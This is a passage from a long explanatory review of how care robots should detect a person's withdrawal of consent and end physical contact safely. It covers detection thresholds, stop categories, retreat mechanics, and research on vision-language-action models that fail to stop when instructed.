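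Arousal may still be useful alongside another signal. The review *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* describes a 2022 study of children after surgery. In that study, skin conductance and facial video together identified significant pain with 90.9% accuracy, better than either alone. The combination caught every case of significant pain but raised a false alarm in 18.2% of the others. Those percentages could come from a test with as few as 22 cases, so the improvement is encouraging but uncertain.

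### When the evidence is strong enough

Since no signal is reliable by itself, the robot needs a rule for acting on uncertain evidence, and decision theory supplies a simple one. Let p be the probability that the person wants the contact to end, given the sensor readings. Let C_F be the loss from a false stop and C_M the loss from a missed withdrawal, and suppose that a correct decision causes no loss.

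If the robot stops, the person wanted it to continue with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × C_M. Stopping is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a missed withdrawal (C_M = 50) is 50 times as bad as a false stop (C_F = 1). The robot should then stop whenever the probability that the person has withdrawn consent is above 1/51, or about 2%, even if it is fairly sure that the person is content.

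To find p, the software starts with a prior, the probability before it takes the new evidence into account. Say there is a 1% chance that the woman currently wants the wash to end. Then she stiffens, and she is five times likelier to stiffen like this if she wants it to end than if she does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five:

0.01/0.99 × 5 = 0.0505

p = 0.0505 / 1.0505 ≈ 4.8%

This is above 2%, so the robot should stop. About 95 of every 100 such stops will interrupt a wash that she wanted, but the expected loss from stopping is 0.95, compared with 2.4 from carrying on. Evidence only twice as likely if she had withdrawn consent as if she had not would have been just enough to justify stopping.

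Whether the robot should stop depends heavily on how much worse a missed withdrawal is than a false stop, which no sensor can measure. If it were only ten times as bad, the threshold for stopping would be 9.1% and the robot would carry on washing her. A care home might reasonably choose a higher ratio for the neck than for the forearm, and the woman should have a say in the ratio when she agrees the terms.

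If a grimace were three times as likely when she has withdrawn consent, the software could multiply the odds by three as well, but only if the grimace and the stiffening were independent given what she wants. They often are not. Cold soap can make her stiffen, grimace and gasp at once, and software that treated these as independent evidence would set p far too high. Counting one signal repeatedly can cause the same error. If she stays stiff for three seconds and the software multiplies the odds by five each second, p climbs from 4.8% to 20% and then to 56%, although nothing new has happened. Engineers therefore need recordings of the signals occurring together, from people who do want contact to end, and such recordings are scarce.

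### Six false stops in ten minutes

A detector can look accurate and still be unbearable to live with. Suppose it checks for withdrawal once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when the person is content. A ten-minute wash contains 600 checks, so she can expect

600 × 0.01 = 6 false stops

If the errors are independent, she has about a one in 400 chance of getting through the wash without a false stop. To average fewer than one false stop per wash, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.17% per check. The children's pain detector, which gave false alarms in 18.2% of painless cases, would be unusable if a robot ran it every second.

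With the weights above, six false stops in a wash count as 6, and one missed withdrawal counts as 50. The detector is worth having only if it catches a withdrawal that the robot would otherwise miss in at least 12% of washes. The true threshold may be higher, because the sixth interruption is probably more annoying than the first, and a carer who is tired of interruptions may switch the detector off.

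One remedy is to require two alarms in a row before the robot stops. If the errors were independent, this would cut false stops to about one in every 17 washes. But a shiver or a cramp lasts longer than a second and can trigger both alarms, so the real improvement would be smaller. The robot would also respond a second later and might miss a flinch. That delay may be acceptable when the signal is a grimace, but not when the person says "stop".

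### Stopping, asking or slowing down

Another remedy is to make each false alarm less disruptive. The robot can lift the pad away and ask, "Shall I carry on?", which bothers a contented person much less than ending the wash. It could also keep the pad on her skin and slow down. The table compares the options at p = 4.8%, using penalties invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost if she is content | Cost if she wants it to end | Expected cost |
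|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Slow down, still touching her | 0.1 | 45 | 2.3 |
| Lift the pad and ask | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| End the wash | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

With these figures, asking is the best choice. It remains better than carrying on until p falls below about 0.7%, so a robot that can pause gently should respond to weaker evidence than one that can only end the wash. Asking becomes less attractive as p rises, because a person who obviously wants the pad gone should not have to answer a question about it, and ending the wash is better once p exceeds about 12%. Slowing down is only slightly better than carrying on, since the robot is still touching someone who may not want it to.

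Asking for consent helps only if the robot can respond appropriately to the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Pepper asked people for permission to touch their buttocks, though it never touched them. Seventeen said yes and four were unsure how to answer. The robot replied "Thank you for letting me know" whatever they said, even to two people who had asked it to repeat the question. If a washing robot gets no answer, or one it cannot interpret, it should keep the pad away and call a carer. It should also ask only once, because people readily give in to a robot that pressures them.

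In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) built a robot that combines all these responses. It pulls a jacket sleeve up a seated person's left arm while the person types messages to a chatbot. If the person reports pain, the robot pauses and asks whether to continue more gently or abort. If they choose "more gentle", it slows down and later checks whether the new speed is better. If they ask it to slow down further when it is already at its minimum speed, it aborts the dressing and says it will call for help.

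The researchers tried this three times, with simulated reports of pain. Two of the dressings were aborted at the elbow. In the third, the robot slowed down twice, the user said that the final speed was comfortable, and the sleeve reached the shoulder. In three other dressings without this strategy, the garment snagged, the force peaked at about 50 to 60 newtons, and the user had to press the emergency stop. The comparison shows that ignoring a snag is dangerous. It does not show that slowing down relieves pain, because the pain was not real and the only participants were two healthy members of the research group.

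A robot has good reason to slow down rather than stop when speed is the problem. People are known to refuse care when carers act too quickly, and someone who says "slow down" has asked for a slower pace. Leaving a jacket halfway up a stiff arm may also be more uncomfortable than finishing carefully, and the third dressing would have failed if the robot had stopped at the first complaint.

A sleeve moving more slowly can pull just as hard, and for longer. In the trial that Rafiq and colleagues describe in detail, the force stayed roughly constant as the speed fell. Slowing down also requires more effort from the person. In that trial, the user had to report pain and then keep asking for lower speeds until there were none left, even though they might have wanted to stop from the beginning. Someone who is shy, tired or confused could easily give up before the last step. A robot that slows down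 without asking may also be ignoring a refusal, even if it looks considerate.

The robot should slow down when the person asks it to, or when they choose a slower speed after a pause. It may also slow its approach before contact to give them more time to object. If the person shows a sign that they may want the contact to end, the robot should lift the pad off the skin and pause, and if they clearly refuse, it should stop.

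Typing is a weak point in this design. A person with one arm in a sleeve can type with only the other hand, and the robot may have moved on by the time they have described the pain. Rafiq and colleagues plan to add speech.

### Signals that should skip the calculation

Some signals are too clear to need weighing against others. They include "stop" from anyone in the room, the agreed taps on the bed rail, the emergency stop, a definite push against the pad, and a limb that the person pulls out of the robot's grip. Each should trigger the stop directly, without waiting for the camera or a language model. VoiceGuard's separate path for "stop" is a good example. Such direct triggers matter even more when a learned model controls the robot's movements.

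Without such a path, weak evidence can outweigh strong evidence. Suppose the woman says "stop" and the software treats this as 100 times more likely if she has withdrawn consent than if she hasn't. From a prior of 1%, p rises to about 50%. The camera then records a calm face in each of the next ten seconds, and the software treats each reading as half as likely if she wants the wash to end than if she doesn't. The odds halve ten times and p falls to about 0.1%, well below the threshold, so the robot keeps washing her even though she said "stop".

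That calculation is wrong because it treats ten readings of the same calm face as ten separate pieces of evidence. Better statistics would not solve the problem, though. The dental patients in Höglund and colleagues' study kept still and hid their fear, and a person who has frozen may show no expression at all. A calm face is therefore weak evidence that someone is content, and it gives no reason to doubt that they meant what they said.

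Tarkhan and colleagues' software has a similar flaw. If it classifies the expression as happy, it multiplies the pain score by 0.7, so a patient who smiles politely at the nurse appears to be in less pain. If the emotion classifier fails, the software assumes a neutral expression. Those choices keep a hospital display steady, but a washing robot should treat a failed or missing reading as unknown and never as reassurance.

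Once the robot detects a clear refusal, other signals may make it respond faster or call for help, but they must not cancel the stop. Calm expressions and steady breathing should count only against ambiguous signs such as stiffening, where they can prevent some false stops. If arousal is the only sign, the robot should at most ask the person a question.

The direct path also makes errors. The word "stop" in a conversation about buses will halt the wash, and the detector needs a threshold for deciding whether the word was said. Here too, a needless stop does less harm than a missed one. If the detector's confidence scores were accurate probabilities, a 10% chance that somebody had said "stop" would be ample reason to lift the pad, whereas the Soma cube robot's rule requires more than 90%.

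### What personal calibration can fix

Many of these errors come from comparing one person with an average. Some people have deep frown lines, a quiet voice or an arm that is always stiff, so the software can record what is normal for each person and look for changes. The pain detector that Taati and colleagues tested does this to allow for wrinkles and lopsided faces, and Cohn and colleagues recommend speech recognisers adapted to the speaker. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier work in which adaptation reduced word errors for dysarthric speakers by about 37%. The same reduction would lower a word error rate of 51% only to about 32%, so a person with severe dysarthria would need another way to stop the robot.

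A baseline's accuracy depends on when the software records it. Tarkhan and colleagues' program records its baseline in the first few seconds of filming, just after surgery, so it may record a grimace as the normal face of a patient who is already in pain. A washing robot that calibrated itself as the pad touched the skin could make the same mistake with someone who was tense from the start. A carer should record the baseline beforehand, when the person is comfortable and the robot is out of reach, and record it again if the person's health or medication changes.

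Calibration does not help when a person freezes, is sedated or turns away from the camera, because there is no change to detect. It also cannot distinguish pleasure from fear in a skin-conductance reading, which may be the same for both. People can practise saying "stop" or tapping the rail, but they cannot produce a genuine wish to escape on request, so calibration cannot teach the software what one looks like.

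The prior can also be personalised, but the robot should only let refusals raise it, and never let a lack of complaints push it below the starting value. If a woman has refused several recent washes, the robot should start from a higher probability and stop more readily. Lowering the prior is riskier. After 50 washes without a complaint, the software might cut her prior from 1% to 0.1%, and then the stiffening that would have stopped the robot gives a p of only 0.5%. She may have been content all along, or she may have learned that complaining makes no difference, and a record of compliance should not make it harder for her to refuse.

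## Ending contact safely and not resuming it

When the robot stops washing the woman, it also has to get the pad off her neck, and halting the arm may not do this. Many robot arms use position control, in which the motors push to keep each joint at a commanded angle. If the software freezes the arm, the commanded angles stay the same and the pad keeps pressing. A frozen gripper likewise keeps hold of whatever is in it.

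She may not be able to push the pad away herself. Block and colleagues note that HuggieBot 2.0's arms are hard to move by hand while the motors are on. An arm without power usually has its brakes locked. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) warn that locking the brakes can injure a person the robot has clamped.

### The three stop categories

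IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in when the motors lose power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms.

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately. The joints would keep turning under their own momentum, so the brakes have to engage at the same time, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
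- **Category 1** brings the arm to a controlled halt along its path and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the arm to the same controlled halt but leaves the power on. According to Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences*, the motor then applies a holding torque.

None of these stops moves the arm away from the person. After a category 2 stop, the pad is still pressing, but the arm can retreat at once because its motors have power. After a category 0 or 1 stop, somebody has to restore the power or release the brakes first. During a controlled stop, an arm moving into the skin also presses deeper as it slows down.

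When a person withdraws consent, the robot should normally retreat before stopping. A Category 0 stop is still necessary when the control system has failed and cannot reliably steer a retreat. Carers then need a way to free the person by hand, and they should practise it. This recommendation is based on how the stop categories work, and no trial has compared the alternatives on people.

### A response-time budget

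Suppose an arm under position control is pressing into someone's body at 50 millimetres per second. It takes 200 milliseconds to detect the person's signal and decide to stop, and 100 milliseconds to brake steadily to a halt. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it travels a further

50 × 0.2 + ½ × 50 × 0.1 = 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 mm

If the tissue has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the added force is

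12.5 × 10 = 125 N

This force is about the weight of 13 kilograms, and a frozen arm keeps applying it until something moves the arm away. A washing stroke runs mostly along the skin, so a pad should rarely press inwards this fast, but it might if the robot misjudged where the body was. Tissue stiffness also varies widely. Rustler and colleagues used 75 newtons per millimetre for the back of the hand, which would produce over 900 N if neither the hand nor the arm gave way.

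Most of the extra travel comes from the 200 milliseconds before braking. If the robot starts to brake as soon as it detects the push, say after 20 milliseconds, and only then interprets it, the arm travels only 3.5 millimetres and adds 35 N. If the arm then keeps accelerating backwards at the same rate, it returns to its position when the push began in about 0.24 seconds, just after the slower arm starts to brake.

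Engineers can also make the arm softer. Under impedance control, an arm behaves like a spring attached to a moving target, so the arm and the tissue share the 12.5 millimetres between them. With an arm stiffness of k_r and a tissue stiffness of k_t, the added force is

F = 12.5 × k_r k_t / (k_r + k_t)

if we ignore the arm's momentum. Škerlj and Haddadin used an arm stiffness of 0.4 newtons per millimetre in their contact tests, which here would add only about 5 N.

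| Control of the arm | Time before it reacts | Added force |
|---|---|---|
| Position control | 200 ms | 125 N |
| Position control | 20 ms | 35 N |
| Impedance control, 2 N/mm | 200 ms | 21 N |
| Impedance control, 0.4 N/mm | 200 ms | 5 N |
| Force control at a constant 5 N | 200 ms | Close to 0 N |

Force control, in which the arm adjusts its position to keep the force constant, looks best in the table, but it makes the robot follow someone who is trying to get away. If the woman draws her neck back, the force falls, and the controller moves the pad after her to restore it. Force control makes a slow decision to end contact less painful, but the robot still has to switch to a different behaviour to end it.

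Switching controllers also takes time. Škerlj and Haddadin timed 100 switches in ROS 2, a widely used open-source software framework for robots, and found an average delay of about 210 milliseconds. Their own version, which prepares every controller in advance, never took more than 0.1 milliseconds. An ordinary software switch could therefore cancel out the time saved by a faster push detector.

### Going limp or backing away

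When a robot arm goes limp, its motors hold up its own weight but otherwise offer no resistance. This requires power, so the arm cannot do it after a category 0 stop. In 30 trials, Škerlj and Haddadin drove an arm into a rigid surface and had it go limp once the force passed 15 N. The arm relieved the force in 0.12 seconds on average. The initial peak was well above 15 N because no controller can react during the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact.

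Going limp works less well if the robot has trapped something. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues compared several reactions on a robot whose three jointed legs hold up one platform. When the platform hit a fixed obstacle, going limp ended the contact 34 milliseconds after the reaction began, and backing away took 74 milliseconds. But when a leg had clamped an object in its joint, going limp did not free it, probably because the unpowered motors still met some resistance as they moved. Backing away freed it fastest, and opening the leg also worked.

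Backing away was slower in the collision partly because the robot planned its retreat from the position it had been trying to reach, which was inside the obstacle. Planning from the arm's actual position would be faster but jerkier. The robot also had to tell whether it had hit or clamped something, and its classifier was right about 80% of the time. If the force kept rising after a misclassification, the robot went limp, the one reaction that had failed to release a clamped object. *SafePR* (2025) describes a robot that also retreats from a collision and opens its structure after clamping, while avoiding collisions with itself.

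These experiments used obstacles and force sensors, with no people in the robot's grip, so they are good evidence about the mechanics but not about how a frightened person would react to each movement.

### Matching the release to the task

| Task | How to end contact | What the wrong choice does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Open both arms | Freezing traps the person; rolling backwards with closed arms drags them along | HuggieBot trials for opening; argument for the rest |
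| Massage | Ease the pressure and lift straight off | Freezing keeps pressing on a sore spot; sliding off sideways drags the skin | Argument |
| Dressing | Slacken the fabric, open the gripper, then back away | Backing away with the sleeve still in the gripper pulls the person's arm | Dressing trials for slackening; argument for the order |
| Lifting | Lower the person onto the nearest support, then let go | Going limp or opening the grip drops them; freezing leaves them hanging | Argument |
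| Work near the eyes | Move the tool straight away from the face without turning it | Freezing leaves it where the person may move into it; going limp lets a knock swing it | Argument |
| Needle in the skin | Stop pushing, then draw it out along its own line or hold it for a clinician | Pulling sideways tears the skin; going limp lets the needle twist | Argument |

Dressing shows why the order matters. When the force on a snagged sleeve passed 35 N, Rafiq and colleagues' robot paused within about 5 milliseconds, but in the incident they describe in detail it took another 0.4 seconds to become compliant. During that time the stopped arm could still hold the fabric tight. In other trials the robot tried to free the sleeve on its own by pulling back and adjusting its path. It resolved 20 of 23 severe snags, in 7.4 seconds on average, but could keep trying for 40 seconds before stopping.

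Waiting forty seconds while a robot untangles a sleeve may be reasonable for someone who wants to get dressed, but a person who has changed their mind should not have to wait. Rafiq and colleagues' robot returns to its home position when it abandons an attempt, which is safe only if it lets go of the garment first. The person may then be left with one arm in a jacket and need someone to help them out of it.

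Lifting is the main exception to ending contact quickly. A robot arm that goes limp supports only its own weight, so it would sink under a person leaning on it. If someone changes their mind halfway out of a chair, the robot should lower them back into it, tell them that it is doing so, and release them once the chair has their weight. This continues the contact for a few seconds after they have refused it, which is acceptable only if every movement serves to end the contact. The robot must not finish the lift just because standing them up would be more convenient.

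With sharp tools, the direction of the retreat matters most. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, point out that a sharp tool is dangerous when it points towards a person but may be safe when it points away. A retreat that turns the tool could therefore be worse than no retreat. One of Škerlj and Haddadin's reflexes moves the tool back by about 9 centimetres without turning it, but takes its direction from the measured force. If a patient jerked their arm sideways, this reflex could move a needle sideways too. A robot holding a needle should instead withdraw it along the line on which it went in.

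### Robots that have to keep their balance

A two-legged humanoid robot cannot safely cut its power while hugging or lifting someone, because it would fall, possibly on them. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated how long a walking humanoid takes to stop after someone crosses a light barrier. Detecting the person takes 11 milliseconds, and the safety electronics and wireless link take roughly another tenth of a second. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced standstill, partly because it may have to finish a step.

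The researchers estimate a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds, which allows 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. If a message is lost, the safety system may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, bringing the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. Consistent with this, the robot always came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in 12 trials in which the researchers interrupted communication. However, the robot was carrying small cubes in these trials, and nobody was holding on to it.

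Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position. If a safe stop is unlikely, or soon will be, the robot can stop before it is too late. The same idea would be useful for touch, since a robot should not begin a hug or a lift unless it can end it safely at every stage. However, their robot ends its stop standing with both arms raised alongside its body, and a robot hugging someone would have to open its arms before raising them.

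### Experiments on pulling back

How a retreat looks to the person also matters. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial robot arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads and had 15 people play a game with it. While the arm traced a figure of eight, one pad turned from blue to red, and the player touched it with a finger. The arm then pulled back in one of three ways:

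- The uniform reflex folded the arm towards its base by the same amount, wherever the person had touched it.
- The location-dependent reflex imitated how people withdraw a hurt arm, and it varied with the place and pressure of the touch.
- The Cartesian reflex moved the touched pad directly away from the finger for half a second.

The uniform reflex got the most votes for feeling safest, seven more than the next option. It also came first for seeming natural and human-like, though by only two votes and one vote respectively. Participants said that they could predict it after a few touches. Similarly, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a robot's fallback behaviour be simple and recognisable. On a standard questionnaire about perceived safety, however, the three reflexes scored almost the same.

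The Cartesian reflex got one more vote than any other as the most appropriate reaction to touch, although some people found it abrupt. It was also the only one that always moved the touched pad away from the person. In some postures, the other two could move it towards them. This should settle the choice for a washing robot, because even a reflex that feels safe could push the pad into someone's neck. Designers could make the Cartesian reflex smoother and let people practise with it, which might give it some of the uniform reflex's predictability.

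In all three reflexes, the robot saved its position at the moment of contact, pulled back, then returned to that position and continued its task. This is sensible if someone has bumped into the arm by accident, but if the woman has pushed the pad off her neck, the robot comes back to her neck a moment later.

Other reflex systems are also designed to resume their task after a reflex. The humanoid in *ReflexArc* (2026) can hit a step with its foot, recover by reflex and finish climbing without using vision. Škerlj and Haddadin's arm waits after a reflex until someone pushes it with more than 10 N, and it can resume its work once the hazard has cleared. The push saves a worker from typing a command. But someone who wanted the arm further away would naturally push it again, and on this robot that second refusal could count as permission to restart.

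In *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch*, people touched a humanoid robot's hand while it was looking away. Twenty-six people met Nao (59 cm tall) and 28 met Pepper (120 cm tall). Each person saw four reactions and chose the most appropriate. The touched hand moved back in two of the reactions and forward in the other two, while the other hand either stayed still or moved forward.

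Thirty-three of the 54 participants chose a reaction in which the touched hand moved back. This majority could be due to chance, since the published test gives p = 0.13, or about 0.10 after correcting an addition error in the total. The comments suggest that size matters. Some people thought the small Nao looked frightened when it drew back, while those who met the larger Pepper more often described forward movements as aggressive. Some also said they would expect a robot to move towards a friend. Moving back seems the better choice for a robot the size of a carer, but these participants wanted the robot's attention and weren't trying to make it leave.

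### After the contact has ended

The robot should acknowledge the withdrawal so that the person knows it has worked. A few calm words such as "I've stopped" are enough, with a light for people who cannot hear them. The robot should move before it speaks, and it should not use the acknowledgement to ask about carrying on.

The robot must not restart by itself. This requirement has the firmest basis because machine safety standards already include it for emergency stops. In Ding and colleagues' system, the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area or released the emergency stop, then confirmed this on a control panel. That confirmation establishes that the hazard has gone, but not that the woman being washed wants the pad back on her skin. A washing robot therefore needs both a reset, which a carer may give, and the woman's permission, which only she can give.

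The robot also must not keep asking whether to continue. It should ask at most once after an ambiguous sign and not at all after a clear refusal. The obedience experiments support this rule only by analogy.

It is better for a carer to talk with the woman and find out what was wrong than for the robot she has just pushed away to do so. If she pushed the pad away because the water was cold, she might be glad of a wash with warmer water, and she would be left dirty if nobody raised the matter again. Human carers often come back later and try another approach. She should also be able to ask for the robot herself whenever she likes.

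Permission given after a stop needs new terms. Suppose a woman stops the wash at 10:12 and tells her carer ten minutes later that the robot may wash her legs. The new consent record covers only her legs and has a new finishing time. The robot should delete the saved position at her neck, announce the touch and approach from its resting position, as it did the first time. An ordinary pause can be simpler. Rafiq and colleagues' robot halts when a user types "pause" and continues from the same point when the user types "resume". That is fine for someone who wants to scratch their nose, provided that the robot is not pressing on them while it waits.

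If the person cannot legally consent, a carer may decide that the robot should try again later, but the robot should also stop that attempt at any new sign of dissent.

The robot should record what the person did and when, how it responded, when the contact ended, and who allowed any later contact. Škerlj and Haddadin mention systems that record the states of robots and people so that engineers can reconstruct what happened. For a bed bath, forces, positions and times will usually be enough, and there is seldom a good reason to keep video of someone undressed. If the person refused to have their neck washed, the next carer and any other robot that might touch them need to know.

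When a robot stops washing a woman because she has withdrawn consent, someone else has to finish whatever cannot wait. She may be wet and cold, with soap on her neck. A carer can bring a towel, ask what was wrong and offer to rinse the soap off by hand. A care home should therefore not let the robot start a wash unless someone is near enough to take over. This will limit how much staff time the robot saves, but without a carer nearby, the woman would have to choose between accepting the robot's touch and lying there wet.

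## Stopping a robot controlled by a learned model

A robot can back away from the woman's neck only if the software moving its arm responds to the command to stop. In a conventional robot, engineers program that response. Many research robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Engineers train it on recordings of robots completing tasks, and it has no written rule for responding to "stop" unless they add one.

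### How the model runs

The model takes in the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's own position, and produces a short batch of movements. The robot carries out the batch, then the cycle repeats with new images. OpenVLA-OFT, which several researchers have tested for stopping, produces eight movements at a time. Each movement is a list of seven numbers, six for how the gripper should shift and turn and one for opening or closing it.

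According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), working in batches reduces the build-up of errors and spreads the cost of running a large model. But it also adds a delay. At 20 movements per second, a batch of eight lasts

8 / 20 = 0.4 seconds

If the woman says "stop" just after a batch begins, the robot may finish all eight movements before the model processes the word. The model then typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to compute a new batch.

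Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how these delays combine. Let T_m be the time the model takes to compute a batch and T_b the time the robot takes to carry it out. If the robot waits for each new batch, its reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between T_m and 2T_m + T_b. If the model computes the next batch while the robot is still moving, the range is T_m to T_m + T_b. With T_m at 0.1 seconds and T_b at 0.4 seconds, this gives:

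| Way of running | Shortest reaction | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits for each batch | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 0.6 s |
| Model computes while the robot moves | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |

With the second method, the robot reacts a little sooner but can move the pad further. At 10 centimetres per second, the pad could travel 5 centimetres before the robot responds, compared with 4 for the robot that stands still while it waits.

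Engineers can shorten the delay by having the robot carry out only the first few movements of each batch. Lu and colleagues' method computes the most urgent movement in one step instead of the usual ten, so the robot can start moving while the model computes the rest. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) cautions that faster computation does not guarantee a more responsive robot, because the timing and smoothness of the movements also matter.

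All these figures assume that the model's next batch will be a stop and that the person's signal reaches the model. The models in these stopping experiments receive images, words and sometimes the robot's position, but no force readings. If the woman pushed against the pad without visibly moving it, such a model would have no direct information about the push.

### Moving without a task

Deleting a model's instruction is not a dependable way to stop a robot, because models do not always keep the robot still when they have no task, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six trained models from five families in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove. They ran each model 200 times with a blank instruction. They counted a robot as still if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres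 of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

None of the 1,200 runs met that standard. Five of the models completed one of the kitchen tasks in 30.5% to 94% of their runs, although nobody had asked for it. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5%, but its gripper touched the stove in 198 of 200 runs.

Impossible instructions did not keep the robot still either. The researchers told two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model to do things like "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Neither held still in any of 400 runs, and they completed some other kitchen task in 61% and 73% of them. Given feasible instructions, the same two models completed 92% and 96% of the tasks, so the words determined which task the robot did, but not whether it moved. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training recordings, which begin with an instruction and end when the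 robot has completed it. Some developers also cut out the moments when the robot is stationary.

One of the three remedies the researchers tried was adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This did not stop any of the six models, and three of them completed more unwanted tasks than before.

The second remedy was a check outside the model. It compared the model's first batch of movements for the given instruction with its first batch for a blank one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked well for five models. For the sixth, π0.5, the check let through 34% of runs with a nonsense instruction and blocked 22% of runs with a genuine one. The check ran only once, at the start, so it could not have responded to someone who changed their mind later.

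For the third remedy, the researchers retrained GR00T with 15% of the instructions replaced by blanks, vague sentences or random letters, which they paired with holding still. In 1,800 runs with blank or meaningless instructions, the retrained models completed no tasks and hardly ever touched anything, but the arm often drifted. The researchers ran the training three times with different random starting conditions. One model kept the arm within 5 centimetres in at least 87.5% of runs for every type of meaningless instruction, while another did so in only 1% of runs for one type. All three still moved when the instruction named an object that was not there.

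Slow drift is a minor fault in an empty kitchen but could be serious when a robot is touching someone. If the tissue has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, an arm under position control that drifts 5 millimetres into the skin adds 50 newtons of force.

### Telling the robot to remain still

*DERAIL* (2026) tested a direct command on five models, replacing the normal instruction with "remain still" from the start. Each model ran 2,000 times in simulation, and the models still completed the original task in 19% to 60% of runs. When the researchers kept the normal instruction but replaced the camera images with a plain colour, success fell below 2%, so the models depended much more on the images than on the words.

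The researchers then trained OpenVLA-OFT to obey the command. They made 100 recordings, each 20 steps long, that paired "remain still" with no arm movement, and mixed in 50 ordinary recordings so that the model would keep its other skills. To test it, they started each of ten kitchen tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps, which gave 50 trials.

The robot kept moving in every trial. In the 100 steps (five seconds) after the instruction changed, the gripper on average travelled 41 centimetres and ended up 23 centimetres from where it had been at the change. The smallest displacement in any trial was 10 centimetres. The batch delay cannot explain this, because the researchers discarded the unfinished batch when the instruction changed and had the model compute a new one immediately.

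Their explanation is that the model infers from the images how the task should continue. In the training recordings, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it. In a separate test, they told OpenVLA-OFT to "remain still" when the gripper was partway to a bowl. The robot lifted the bowl in all 20 trials, and in 17 out of 20 when they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. When they froze the images at the start of the task, so that the model could not see the gripper's progress, the robot never lifted the bowl, though its arm still moved.

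Real robots have similar trouble changing course. The researchers told a robot arm running the model π0 to pick up a red or a blue block, then changed the colour partway through. The arm picked up the correct block in 14 of 40 trials when they changed the instruction after 20 steps, and in only 8 of 40 when they changed it after 30. They then computed movements for the new task and for other tasks that might be drawing the robot away from it, and steered the arm away from the movements for those other tasks. Successes rose from 22 to 52 out of 80. This method can help redirect a robot to another object, but the trials did not test whether it could make the robot stop.

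A model trained on recordings of bed baths could develop the same problem. In those recordings, a pad close to an arm would nearly always go on to wipe it. The model might then be hardest to stop when the pad is nearest the skin, when missing a withdrawal of consent matters most. This extrapolates from results with bowls and blocks, but engineers should test for it before such a model touches anyone.

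### Refusing a task but finishing it

Developers can also train a model never to do a particular task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several models trained this way refused the task at the outset but finished it if it was already under way. They used OpenVLA-OFT and 11 simulated tasks, prohibiting one at a time. The original model began the task, and a retrained model took over either early on or about halfway through, with up to 40 trials per task for each takeover point.

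The clearest failure involved a model trained to return the arm to its resting position instead of doing the prohibited task. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but it did in 97.5% of trials when it took over early and in every trial when it took over halfway. This model would have passed a test that only checked whether the robot would begin the task.

Leaving the task unfinished could also cause an accident. When the same model took over halfway through the task with a wine bottle in the gripper, it never put the bottle on the rack, but something fell in 65% of trials.

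To fix this, the researchers trained the model on examples of stopping at every stage. They kept the images and the instruction from recordings of the prohibited task but changed the movements. They set the six numbers for the arm to "no motion" and left the gripper's current command unchanged, so that a hand holding a bottle would keep holding it. The training data also included normal recordings of the permitted tasks. After a takeover, the original model completed the prohibited tasks in 99.7% of trials, and the retrained model did so in 1.3%. Nothing fell, and success on the permitted tasks stayed between 93% and 97%.

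The examples had to cover the whole task. When the researchers took examples only from before the gripper closed, the model still completed the prohibited task in nearly every takeover trial. Spreading the same number of examples across the task reduced this to 0.6% of trials. This may partly explain why training failed in *DERAIL*, where the gripper was open in every "remain still" recording, so none showed a robot that had already picked something up.

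Training can therefore do more than *DERAIL* suggests, but it is still not dependable enough to be the only way to stop a robot. The retrained model still finished one task, moving a bowl to a plate, 27.5% of the time when it took over halfway. When the researchers watched the four bowl tasks for twice as long, completions after a halfway takeover rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, so the hold sometimes failed later.

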